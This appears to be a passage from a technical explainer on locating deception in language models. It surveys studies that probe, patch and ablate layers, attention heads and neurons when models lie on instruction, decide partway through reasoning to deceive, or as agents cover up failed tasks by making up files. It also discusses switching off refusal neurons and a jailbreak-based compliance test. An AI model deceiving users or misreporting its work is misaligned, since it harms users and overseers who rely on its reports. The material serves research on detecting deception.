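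A curve of probe accuracy by layer shows where a probe can read a property at the chosen token, not where the model produces it. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 adds a certain vector to the residual stream whenever the model is about to lie. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can find it in layer 11, 20 or 30. Many neurons in those layers may also respond to it. The curve might peak at layer 25 only because the rest of the stream interferes less there.

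The model can also have all the information it needs before a probe can read the property. In the True/False task, an answer is deceptive if it doesn't match the truth of the statement. If the stream has one entry for the truth of the statement (1 for true, −1 for false) and one for the planned answer (1 for "True", −1 for "False"), the honest cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the deceptive ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every direction then gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

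A gated neuron in the next layer can multiply the two entries. With g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), its activation is 0.73 or 0.27 in the honest cases and −0.73 or −0.27 in the deceptive ones. The mismatch is now easy to read from the activation's sign, although the model worked out the truth and the answer in earlier layers.

The curve also depends on the token. When the prompt tells the model to lie, the curve is high from the first layer at the word "lie", but flat at the last prompt token until attention has carried the instruction there. To find out where the model produces a lie, researchers have to intervene on its activations and see whether the answer changes.

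### Locating instructed lies

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), an early study of this kind, used Llama-2-70b-chat, a long outdated model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. The researchers collected simple statements that a smaller model could classify as true or false with more than 85% confidence, and told the large model either to be honest or to lie about them. When lying, the model tended to put filler words before "True" but not before "False", so they wrote the opening of each reply so that the next word would be the answer. With the best prompts, accuracy was above 95% under honest instructions and below 5% under instructions to lie.

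Campbell and colleagues then trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token to predict whether the statement was true. In the early-middle layers, many probes trained under honest instructions were also up to 90% accurate when the model was instructed to lie. After about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10% for many of them because they labelled most true statements false and most false statements true. The model appeared to represent whether the statement was true in earlier layers and then reverse that representation in later ones.

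The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They copied attention head outputs from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 tokens, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. On 50 statements, they then left each of the 320 heads in these layers out of the patch in turn and found that only 46 helped to restore the correct answer. Patching only those 46 raised accuracy to 83% on the full set of science statements, compared with 64% for all 320. A third method, which erases whatever a linear probe could use to tell true from false, also had its largest effects in layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29.

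The number of tokens in the patch made a large difference. With the same 46 heads and science statements, the results were:

| Tokens patched | Accuracy under the instruction to lie |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

Someone who patched only the final token would have concluded that these heads hardly matter. The study patched only attention heads, so it doesn't show which layers contain neurons that matter for lying.

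*Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024) looked for a common pattern in 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and reports three stages. A blog post on the work, *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, illustrates them with the residual stream of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer model, at the last token of the prompt. Prompts with the instruction to lie separate from prompts with the honest instruction at around layer 8 or 9, and true statements separate from false ones at around layer 13 or 14.

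In the last stage, the vector from the average true statement to the average false one rotates. The vectors for the honest and lying instructions are parallel at around layer 13, then become perpendicular, and point in opposite directions by about layer 19. In Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the post, the two vectors stayed nearly parallel through the last layer, and the model never lied when told to.

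The post interprets the rotation as the model inverting its own belief, but late layers may just represent the answer the model is about to give. A model told to lie should answer "False" to a true statement, so the vectors would point in opposite directions in any model that complies and stay parallel in any model that doesn't. Campbell and colleagues also say that their flip might reflect truth, intent or just the answer token.

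*An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, also from 2024, converted the residual stream at intermediate layers into predictions of the next token. Its results suggest that these predictions converge on the model's answer in earlier layers when the model tells the truth than when it lies.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, came closer to neurons by intervening on feed-forward blocks. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, simple factual questions and told it either to answer or to lie. In one example, they asked for the capital of Australia and used the same method to read predictions from intermediate layers. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra". At the template tokens that follow, the predictions included wrong cities such as Sydney, and the model finally answered "Melbourne".

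To test whether the template tokens contribute to the lie, Huan and colleagues zeroed the output of the feed-forward blocks at those tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 prompts. In layers 1 to 15, this made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same intervention had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth, except for a dip around layer 2. The researchers attribute that dip to their automatic scoring missing correct answers that the model had rephrased.

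Blocking attention between particular tokens showed that the template tokens pick up the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The final token then reads the result at around layer 13. Zeroing feed-forward blocks, however, had its greatest effect around layer 2, well before the template tokens have picked up most of this information, so the blocks in the first few layers are unlikely to be working on the lie itself. They may do general processing that later layers need to follow an unusual instruction, in which case zeroing them would also disrupt instructions unrelated to deception. Zeroing also removed tens of thousands of neurons at a time, so it can't show that any one of them matters.

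Huan and colleagues also measured how strongly the residual stream pointed in a direction that separates lying from honest prompts. This signal was minimal in layers 0 to 10, varied a lot in layers 10 to 15 and was steady from layer 15 on. So the layers that matter most for producing the lie come before the layers where it is easiest to detect. The comparison is rough, because they measured the signal over whole responses but intervened at the template tokens.

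### Finding the sentence where a trace turns deceptive

When a model isn't told to lie, it may decide to deceive partway through its reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, locate this moment by resampling. They cut off a reasoning trace after a given sentence, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how many continuations end in deception. Repeating this at other sentences shows how the probability of deception changes along the trace.

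Suppose the van dealer's model has written 12 sentences about the buyer's budget, and 9 of 50 continuations deny the gearbox fault. The 13th sentence is "I'd better keep the gearbox out of this." After it, 38 of 50 continuations deny the fault, so the probability of denial has risen from 0.18 to 0.76. Merrill and Srivastava count any rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next as a commitment to deceive. With 50 samples on each side, such a rise is at least three standard errors.

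The dataset has 100,000 traces, half of them deceptive, from four reasoning models. The traces come from five environments in which deception is advantageous but the model isn't instructed to deceive: a card game with bluffing, directions through a maze, financial advice, used-car sales and negotiation over a job offer. Each trace's label depends on the state of the environment, such as whether the cards match the player's claim.

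The share of deceptive traces with a commitment sentence ranged from 16.0% in GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% in R1-Distill Qwen-7B, and was below half in three of the four models. Many traces may therefore have no single turning point. Where there was one, it came on average 57% to 67% of the way through, so an average over the whole trace would mostly cover tokens from before the commitment, when the same text could still have led to an honest answer.

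Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four environments and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only the words in these sentences reached an AUROC of at most 0.544, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while those that used the final layer's activations reached 0.645 to 0.714, depending on the model.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that support the commitment. They compared a deceptive sentence with an honest one that follows the same text, and patched head outputs from the honest sentence into the deceptive one. For the card game, they picked the smallest set of heads that, when patched, at least halved the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total.

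Patching the same heads in the other four environments reduced the probability by 30.7% to 77.3%, depending on the model. Patching randomly chosen heads typically reduced it by less than 15%, though the reduction reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. This is good evidence that different kinds of deception rely on some of the same attention heads.

However, the test measures the probability of only one sentence, and a model that avoids that sentence can still deceive in the next. In a behavioural test on R1-Distill Qwen-7B, the researchers steered the selected heads towards honesty for 50 tokens, and the deception rate fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. Some labels are also too broad. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even an honest mistake.

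### Reading deception before an agent acts

Researchers studying agents have even more tokens to choose from, because an agent carries out a task over many steps. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete properly because, for example, a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could report the problem or cover it up, for instance by making up the file. For each run, the researchers identified the decisive step, where the agent first revealed which it would do, and used only the steps before it.

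Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each step, then over the steps, separately at every layer. A detector trained on 1,500 runs compared the resulting vectors from all layers with those of known honest and deceptive runs. On 500 new runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.894, which rose to 0.904 when they left out the last seven steps before the decisive one.

The two figures may come from different mixes of tasks, because a run needs at least eight steps before the decisive one to have anything left after the cut. The second figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the signal is just as strong seven steps earlier. In a separate test, the researchers applied the detectors from the beginning of the run without retraining them. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step and 0.800 after ten.

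Li and colleagues ran the agent at a temperature of zero, so it always picks the most probable token and should behave the same way each time it gets the same task. The honest and deceptive runs therefore come from different tasks, whereas Merrill and Srivastava compared continuations of the same text. The detector may partly respond to what happened during the task, such as how many searches failed. The near-chance result after one step suggests that the task description alone doesn't reveal the outcome, although detectors trained on many steps might do badly on one step for other reasons.

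Steering gives some evidence that the signal affects behaviour. Of the 216 runs that the detector flagged and that would otherwise have ended in deception, 121 ended honestly after steering pushed the activations towards honesty. But the detector reads every layer at once, so the study doesn't show which layer or neuron to look at.

### Depth and the type of lie

The best layer might also depend on what the model is lying about. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B at 20% and 66% of its depth. They tested the probes on four kinds of lie that differed from the training examples, averaging the activations over the response.

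The table gives the AUROC of their standard linear probe. The last two columns are for a probe trained on half of the test dataset itself and tested on the other half. This probe reads the tokens of a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Type of lie | Standard probe, 20% | Standard probe, 66% | Same-dataset probe, 20% | Same-dataset probe, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
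| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the dataset, with the deeper layer better for the first two kinds of lie and the shallower one better for the two that involve hazardous subjects. Their figures could also mean that the deeper layer still distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones, but that the direction the probe learned from other lies is reversed. Reversing the probe's scores changes the AUROC of 0.31 to 0.69, which is better than 0.64. The same-dataset probes do at least as well at the deeper layer for all four kinds of lie.

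The type of lie therefore seems to have more effect on whether a probe transfers than on the depth at which the lie is readable. A neuron could also fail to transfer, activating strongly for one kind of lie and weakly for another. Two depths are also too few to locate a peak. Moustafa and colleagues chose 66% because they thought the results of Boxo and colleagues showed a sharp decline in the last third of the network, but Boxo and colleagues describe the decline as slight.

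### Whether the studies agree

Models differ in their number of layers, so the fairest comparison is by share of total depth:

| Study and model | Method | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, Llama-2-70b-chat | Patching attention heads | 19–23 of 80 | 24–29% |
| *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, Llama-2-7b-chat | Reading the rotation | 13–19 of 32 | 41–59% |
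| Huan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Zeroing feed-forward blocks | 1–15 of 32 | 3–47% |
| Huan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Reading the lying signal | 15–30 of 32 | 47–94% |
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Zeroing blocks and blocking attention | 13–23 of 28 | 46–82% |
| *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Mistral 7B | Reading the last prompt token | 16–21 of 32 | 50–66% |

In the Llama models, interventions work best in the first half of the network, and lies are easiest to read from the middle onwards. This is consistent with models producing a lie before it becomes readable. Qwen2.5 7B doesn't follow this pattern, because interventions on it work mostly in the second half.

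The depths also differ between studies that looked at nearly the same thing. The flip in Llama-2-70b-chat and the rotation in Llama-2-7b-chat are both reversals in how the model represents truth at the last token, and the models belong to the same family. But the reversal happens at about a quarter of the depth in the large model and around the middle in the small one, so a layer number, or even a percentage of depth, doesn't carry over from one model to another.

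None of these studies scored individual neurons, and their layer ranges together cover almost the whole network, so they give little reason to exclude any layer from a neuron search. Recording every layer takes little extra computation because the model runs them all anyway, but it increases the number of candidate neurons from which the researcher picks the best.

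## Scoring how well a neuron tracks deception

Once the researcher has chosen the tokens, each neuron has one number per response. A score measures how well those numbers separate deceptive responses from honest ones, and the researcher ranks the neurons by it. Different scoring methods can put different neurons at the top.

### Scores computed from activations

Take three made-up neurons and eight of the van dealer's replies, four deceptive (D1 to D4) and four honest (H1 to H4):

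| Neuron | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest score is the difference in means, the average activation on deceptive replies minus the average on honest ones. For R, this is 3 − 1 = 2.

The standardised difference divides that by the typical spread within a group:

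standardised difference = (mean of D − mean of H) / √((variance of D + variance of H) / 2)

R's variances are 16.67 and 0.67, so the spread is √8.67 = 2.94 and the score is 2 / 2.94 = 0.68.

For AUROC, a tie between a deceptive reply and an honest one counts as half:

AUROC = (pairs where D is higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

R has 16 pairs. The deceptive reply is higher in eight and level in four, so the AUROC is 10/16, or 0.63.

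The last score is the correlation between the neuron's activation and a label that is 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones. When the two groups are the same size, it equals the difference between their mean activations divided by twice the standard deviation of all activations across both groups.

| Neuron | Difference in means | Standardised difference | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
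| R | 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| S | 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| T | 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

R has the largest difference in means only because of reply D1, without which its average is 1 in both groups. S is the only neuron that separates the groups perfectly, but its high activation on D4 inflates the spread and lowers its standardised difference. T gets one pair wrong (D4 against H1) but still has the highest standardised difference, because its activations vary little within each group.

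When all neurons are scored on the same replies, the correlation r is an increasing function of the standardised difference d (here, r = d / √(d² + 3)). The two measures therefore rank the neurons in the same order, and a researcher gains nothing by computing both.

A more basic problem with the difference in means is that it depends on an arbitrary scale. If you multiply a neuron's second input vector u by ten and divide its output vector by ten, the model behaves exactly as before, but the difference in means is ten times larger. The other three scores don't change. AUROC also ignores any shift that affects all of a neuron's activations equally. *H-Neurons*, the hallucination study, relied on this when it applied its probes to versions of the same models from before instruction training. That training changes the typical size of activations, so a fixed threshold would have been unreliable.

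All four scores miss a neuron whose activation is either very high or very low in deceptive replies and in between in honest ones, because the high and low values cancel out. The scores also don't measure whether a neuron influences what the model writes.

### Contrastive neuron attribution

The AI company Nous Research has a method called contrastive neuron attribution that uses the difference in means. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, run two sets of prompts through a model, one with the property of interest and one without. They record every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and compute for each neuron

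δ = mean activation on prompts with the property − mean activation on prompts without it

They keep the 0.1% of neurons with the largest δ in either direction, across all layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, that is about 459. They also exclude neurons that respond to almost anything, meaning those that rank among the 0.1% most active neurons on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts.

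The method needs "as few as eight pairs" of prompts for some behaviours, according to *Model Neuroscience*, a Nous Research web page presenting it. Herring and colleagues used eight prompts of each kind for most purposes and 100 of each for their main benchmark. With only eight prompts in a group, one prompt that raises a neuron's activation by 8 raises the group's mean by 1, so the method could easily pick neurons like R.

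So far the method has been applied to refusal. Switching off the neurons it found cut refusals of harmful requests by more than half in six of eight models. The neurons were concentrated in the last tenth of the layers in every sample task, even in models without instruction training. This concentration may reflect how the models work, but a score that depends on activation scale would produce it for any behaviour if activations are generally larger in late layers.

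Somebody could easily apply this method to deception, using eight prompts that tell the model to lie and eight that tell it to be honest. But the method measures activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model replies, so the top neurons would be ones that respond to the instruction.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score in the usual sense measures how a neuron affects the output, which contrastive neuron attribution doesn't do, despite its name. To compute such a score, the researcher first picks an output measure m, such as the model's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes" as the next token. The gradient of m with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass gives this gradient for every neuron, which takes much less compute than changing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time.

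The simplest such score is activation × gradient, or change in activation × gradient when there are two prompts to compare. It can be badly wrong if the gradient isn't constant. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 0 on the honest prompt and 3 on the deceptive one, and m depends on it as 6a − a². Changing a from 0 to 3 raises m by 9. But the gradient, 6 − 2a, is zero at a = 3, so the score is zero if it uses the gradient on the deceptive prompt.

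Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the way from one activation to the other. In the version that Arora and colleagues use for single neurons, with a₀ for the activation on the comparison prompt, a₁ for the activation on the prompt of interest and m′ for the gradient,

IG = (a₁ − a₀) × ∫₀¹ m′(a₀ + t(a₁ − a₀)) dt

In practice, the researcher replaces the integral with an average over n steps:

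IG ≈ (a₁ − a₀) × (1/n) × Σ m′(a₀ + (i/n)(a₁ − a₀)), for i = 1 to n

With three steps, the gradients in the example are 4, 2 and 0. Their average is 2, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. With ten steps the estimate is 8.1, and as the number of steps grows it approaches 9, the true effect of switching this neuron alone. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes, but got better results in almost all settings with RelP, which needs only one. RelP computes the gradient on a copy of the model in which linear approximations replace the non-linear operations. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour in matching verbs to subjects. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applies integrated gradients to truthfulness.

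Choosing m is the hard part for deception. If every lie in the dataset is a "No", as with the gearbox, then using the score of "No" minus the score of "Yes" will rank neurons highly for promoting the word "No" in any context. A better choice is the score of the deceptive answer minus the score of the honest one, on a dataset where the lie is "Yes" half of the time. A neuron that promotes "No" then raises m in one half and lowers it in the other, so its average effect is close to zero. This works only when the lie comes down to one word, so it can't be used for the dealer's half-truth about the oil change.

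### Comparing the rankings

How much does the choice of method matter in real models? Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, compared four methods on refusal. Their own method runs each prompt twice, once with a change such as a misspelt keyword, and scores a neuron by

importance = (output vector · refusal direction) × change in activation

The refusal direction points from words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", to words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry". The method needs no gradients, but it measures only a neuron's direct contribution to the final scores, not its effect through later layers.

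Liu and colleagues switched off the top 10 or 50 neurons from each ranking and measured how much the gap between the two sets of words changed. A larger drop means the ranking found neurons that matter more for refusal.

| Model | Integrated gradients, top 10 | Perturbation, top 10 | Integrated gradients, top 50 | Perturbation, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −2.1% | +4.5% | −29.8% | −29.2% |
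| Qwen3-4B | −40.7% | −56.2% | −37.5% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.5% | −26.4% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −48.5% | −50.7% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +4.5% | +3.6% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −22.2% | −10.7% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

No method is best in every model. The plain gradient did best on Llama-3.2-3B with ten neurons (−18.7%), but switching off its top ten in Qwen3.5-2B widened the gap by 31.6%, so those were the wrong neurons. Liu and colleagues argue that gradient methods find neurons that are important in general, whereas theirs finds the ones specific to the task. That is hard to reconcile with their own results for 50 neurons, where integrated gradients beat their method in five of the six models, though only narrowly in the smallest.

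They also tried ranking neurons by the size of the change in activation alone. Switching off the top 50 neurons on that list had less effect than switching off the top 10, because some of the additional neurons opposed refusal and cancelled out the others. A list of neurons ranked by AUROC or mean difference could have the same problem, since some of its neurons might promote the lie and others the truth.

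*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also supports using gradients. It compares eight scores for sorting neurons into groups on a million prompts. On its measure of coverage, activation × gradient reached 9.94%, while three scores based only on activations reached between 2.5% and 2.7%.

Different scoring methods produce lists of neurons that overlap only partly. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used several methods to each select 30% of the units in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. It measured overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on either. Lists from attribution methods overlapped by 0.63 to 0.68. In the feed-forward blocks, lists from simpler methods based on weights or average activations overlapped by only 0.44 in Llama and 0.37 in Qwen. Two random lists of that length would overlap by about 0.18. A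 search for deception neurons would keep far fewer than 30% of them, and the overlap may well be lower among the top-ranked neurons.

### Sparse probes

The scores so far treat each neuron separately. A sparse probe considers all of them together and selects a small group. It is a logistic regression, which adds up the activations a₁, a₂ and so on with a weight for each neuron and converts the sum into a probability:

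z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. With 348,160 neurons and a few thousand examples, many different sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly. The probe therefore also pays an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight:

loss = −Σ log(probability given to the correct label) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

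This penalty makes most weights exactly zero. Moving a weight from zero to a small value w adds λ|w| to the loss, so it helps only if it improves the fit by more than that. For most neurons it doesn't, so the weight stays at zero. A squared penalty (L2) would add only λw², which is negligible when w is tiny, so almost every neuron would end up with a small nonzero weight.

In the toy table, the probe starts by giving every reply a probability of 0.5. At that point, the fit improves at a rate of 4.0 per unit of weight for R, 1.6 for S and 0.6 for T. Each rate is twice the neuron's difference in means. With λ = 3, only R gets a nonzero weight. If the researcher first rescales each neuron's activations to have a standard deviation of 1, the rates become four times the correlation, or 1.5, 2.3 and 3.1, and only T gets a nonzero weight. So a sparse probe has the same problem with scale as the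 difference in means, unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

Researchers call the neurons with nonzero weights the selected neurons because the probe's predictions depend only on them. But a neuron with zero weight may still track the label. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal and one already has a weight, giving the other a weight wouldn't improve the fit enough to justify the penalty.

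### How the hallucination neurons were found

The most thorough use of a sparse probe on single neurons is *H-Neurons*, which a group at Tsinghua University released in December 2025. The paper is about hallucination, but its method would work almost unchanged for deception.

The researchers started with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They asked the model each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and kept the question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. Refusals such as "I don't know" didn't count as wrong answers. This gave 1,000 questions that the model reliably answered correctly and 1,000 on which it reliably made something up. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer, so that phrases like "The answer is" wouldn't dilute the search.

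They didn't use raw activations. A strongly active neuron can have a short output vector and contribute very little, so they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output at each token, a measure known as CETT:

CETT = length of (activation × output vector) / length of the feed-forward block's whole output

This solves the problem of scale but discards the activation's sign. A neuron with an activation of 1.76 in honest answers and −1.76 in deceptive ones pushes the residual stream in opposite directions, yet the numerator is the same for both. That may be acceptable for hallucination, but a search for deception neurons could miss those whose activations reverse sign.

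The researchers averaged CETT over the answer tokens of each response and, separately, over its other tokens, so each response produced two training examples. Only the answer tokens of a hallucinated response counted as positive. Correct answers and all the other tokens counted as negative, which stops the probe from picking neurons that respond to any factual claim or are simply active throughout. (One formula in the paper has the labels for correct and hallucinated answers the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

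They then trained a probe with an L1 penalty. They tried a range of penalty strengths (λ) and chose the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. There are only about 35 in Gemma 3 4B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

For the test, they sampled one response per question, without the ten-out-of-ten filter, and balanced the correct and hallucinated responses. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (web searches) and BioASQ (biomedicine), along with a set about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". They compared the H-Neuron probe with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy with random neurons, then with H-Neurons.

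| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.7 / 78.4 | 56.1 / 71.5 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1 / 81.0 | 56.8 / 71.3 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 / 76.9 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 68.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 / 70.1 | 53.0 / 63.3 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
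| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 / 82.7 | 58.9 / 67.2 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

H-Neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where H-Neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons 50.6%. The paper nevertheless describes the neurons as robust across all its settings. The probe's threshold, which came from trivia questions, may have been wrong for this kind of question. AUROC would show whether the ranking still held. It's also possible that this model's nine neurons track something about wrong trivia answers that outright inventions don't share.

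### What the comparison with random neurons proves

The comparison between H-Neurons and random neurons is weaker evidence than the table makes it look. The probe selected the H-Neurons from hundreds of thousands of candidates because they predict hallucination on trivia questions. They were therefore almost certain to beat random neurons on more trivia questions, unless the probe had found only noise.

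The TriviaQA column mainly rules out noise. The other columns are more informative because the probe wasn't trained on biomedical questions. A gain of 7 to 17 percentage points on BioASQ means the neurons track something that trivia and biomedical questions have in common.

But the comparison can't show that these neurons are special. The next 35 on the list might have done just as well. You could test this by removing the selected neurons, retraining the probe and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Cavus and colleagues later audited the study and confirmed that a few neurons can detect hallucinations, but not that only those neurons can. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe using at most a few dozen random neurons, out of more than two million, was right 68.4% of the time on TriviaQA, so many parts of the model must carry some information about hallucination.

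A better comparison group would be neurons from the same layers with similar levels of activity. It would also help to know how well one could detect deception without looking inside the model, for instance from its confidence in its answer.

### Scaling the neurons up and down

The researchers also wanted to know what the neurons do. They multiplied the activation of every H-Neuron by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering, where 0 switches the neurons off and 1 leaves them alone. They suspected that hallucination is one form of what they call over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. So they measured four kinds of compliance:

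- accepting a false premise, such as a question about the feathers of cats
- adopting false information from the prompt
- giving up a correct answer when the user says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- answering harmful questions wrapped in a jailbreak prompt

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. Compliance is a percentage, so raising the factor from 0 to 3 seems to add only about 7 to 9 percentage points. The increase wasn't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, caving in to the user's doubts became more common and then less common. The researchers think strong amplification may push the model outside its normal range.

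I would have more confidence in these results if there were a control.

Tripling the activation of any few dozen neurons might make a model less careful, and the study reports no run that tested this by scaling the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The second test is also a debatable measure of over-compliance. Its prompt supplies a passage and asks the model to answer from it, so a model that repeats the passage's false claim is arguably doing what it should.

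The researchers selected neurons using labels for hallucination and concluded that the neurons encode something broader, a disposition to comply. If they are right, a search using labels for deception could just as easily find neurons that encode something broader than deception.

### From hallucination to deception

Hallucination differs from deception because a model that hallucinates doesn't represent its answer as false. The H-Neurons, which are associated with hallucination, may therefore track missing knowledge. If so, their activity during a confident lie should be similar to their activity during a truthful answer.

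To adapt the method, a researcher would start with questions that the model answers correctly ten times out of ten, then ask them again in a setting where the model lies. The positive examples would be the answer tokens from the lies. The negative examples would be the answer tokens from honest responses, the remaining tokens from both honest and lying responses, and hallucinated answers to other questions. Without the hallucinated answers, the probe could succeed using neurons that respond to any false statement.

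This experiment would be cleaner than the original in one respect, because an honest answer and a lie can be responses to the same question. In the original, hallucinated and correct answers necessarily come from different questions, and the hallucinated ones are presumably about more obscure subjects. But something has to make the model lie, and if that is an instruction, the probe may select neurons that respond to the instruction. Spontaneous deception avoids this problem, but the ten-out-of-ten filter would then discard the prompts on which the model sometimes lies and sometimes doesn't, which are the only ones that allow a comparison with identical wording.

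No published study appears to have scored single feed-forward neurons on deceptive versus honest answers. Several come close, and their titles or terms can mislead. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* and *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) both use "neuron" to mean a learned feature. *A Few Bad Neurons* studies sycophancy and picks features by the size of their weights in a probe. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) ranks "honesty-critical neurons" by how much changes to their weights affect performance on honesty tasks, but it doesn't compare honest answers with deceptive ones.

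In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models from 2024 to judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. They replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on the other statement in the pair, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct verdict fell. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for 52.7% of that preference. In the models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral, two neurons in each accounted for 54% to 57%. The researchers first noticed these neurons because their activations separated true statements from false ones most sharply, so a simple activation score can lead to neurons with a large effect.

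These experiments didn't involve lying, but repeating them with an instruction to lie would be easy. When the model lies, the activation of the neuron in layer 18 should stay the same if it tracks the truth of the statement, and flip if it tracks the model's verdict. Either way, its AUROC for deception would be about 0.5 on a balanced set of true and false statements, so a search for deception neurons would miss it.

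## Choosing the best of many thousands of neurons

Researchers can easily make two errors when they pick the highest-scoring neurons. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some neurons unrelated to deception will pass any ordinary test by luck, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. The other error is selection bias. Even if the top neuron does track deception, its score is too high because it ranked first partly by luck on these particular answers.

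Selection bias can occur without any false positives. Suppose a model has 100 neurons that track deception, each with a true AUROC of 0.65, and a researcher tests them on 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers. The measured scores scatter around 0.65, and the highest is about 0.75. The researcher has found a real deception neuron but reports a score about 0.10 too high. On new answers, the neuron scores about 0.65.

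### What a search finds by luck

Now take the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, and suppose that none of them has anything to do with deception. The researcher again has 100 answers of each kind. If the neurons are independent of each other (they aren't, but it simplifies the arithmetic), each one's AUROC has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂)) = √(201 / 120,000) = 0.041

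where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of deceptive and honest answers. An ordinary test at the 5% level accepts any neuron that scores below 0.42 or above 0.58. About 17,400 neurons will pass.

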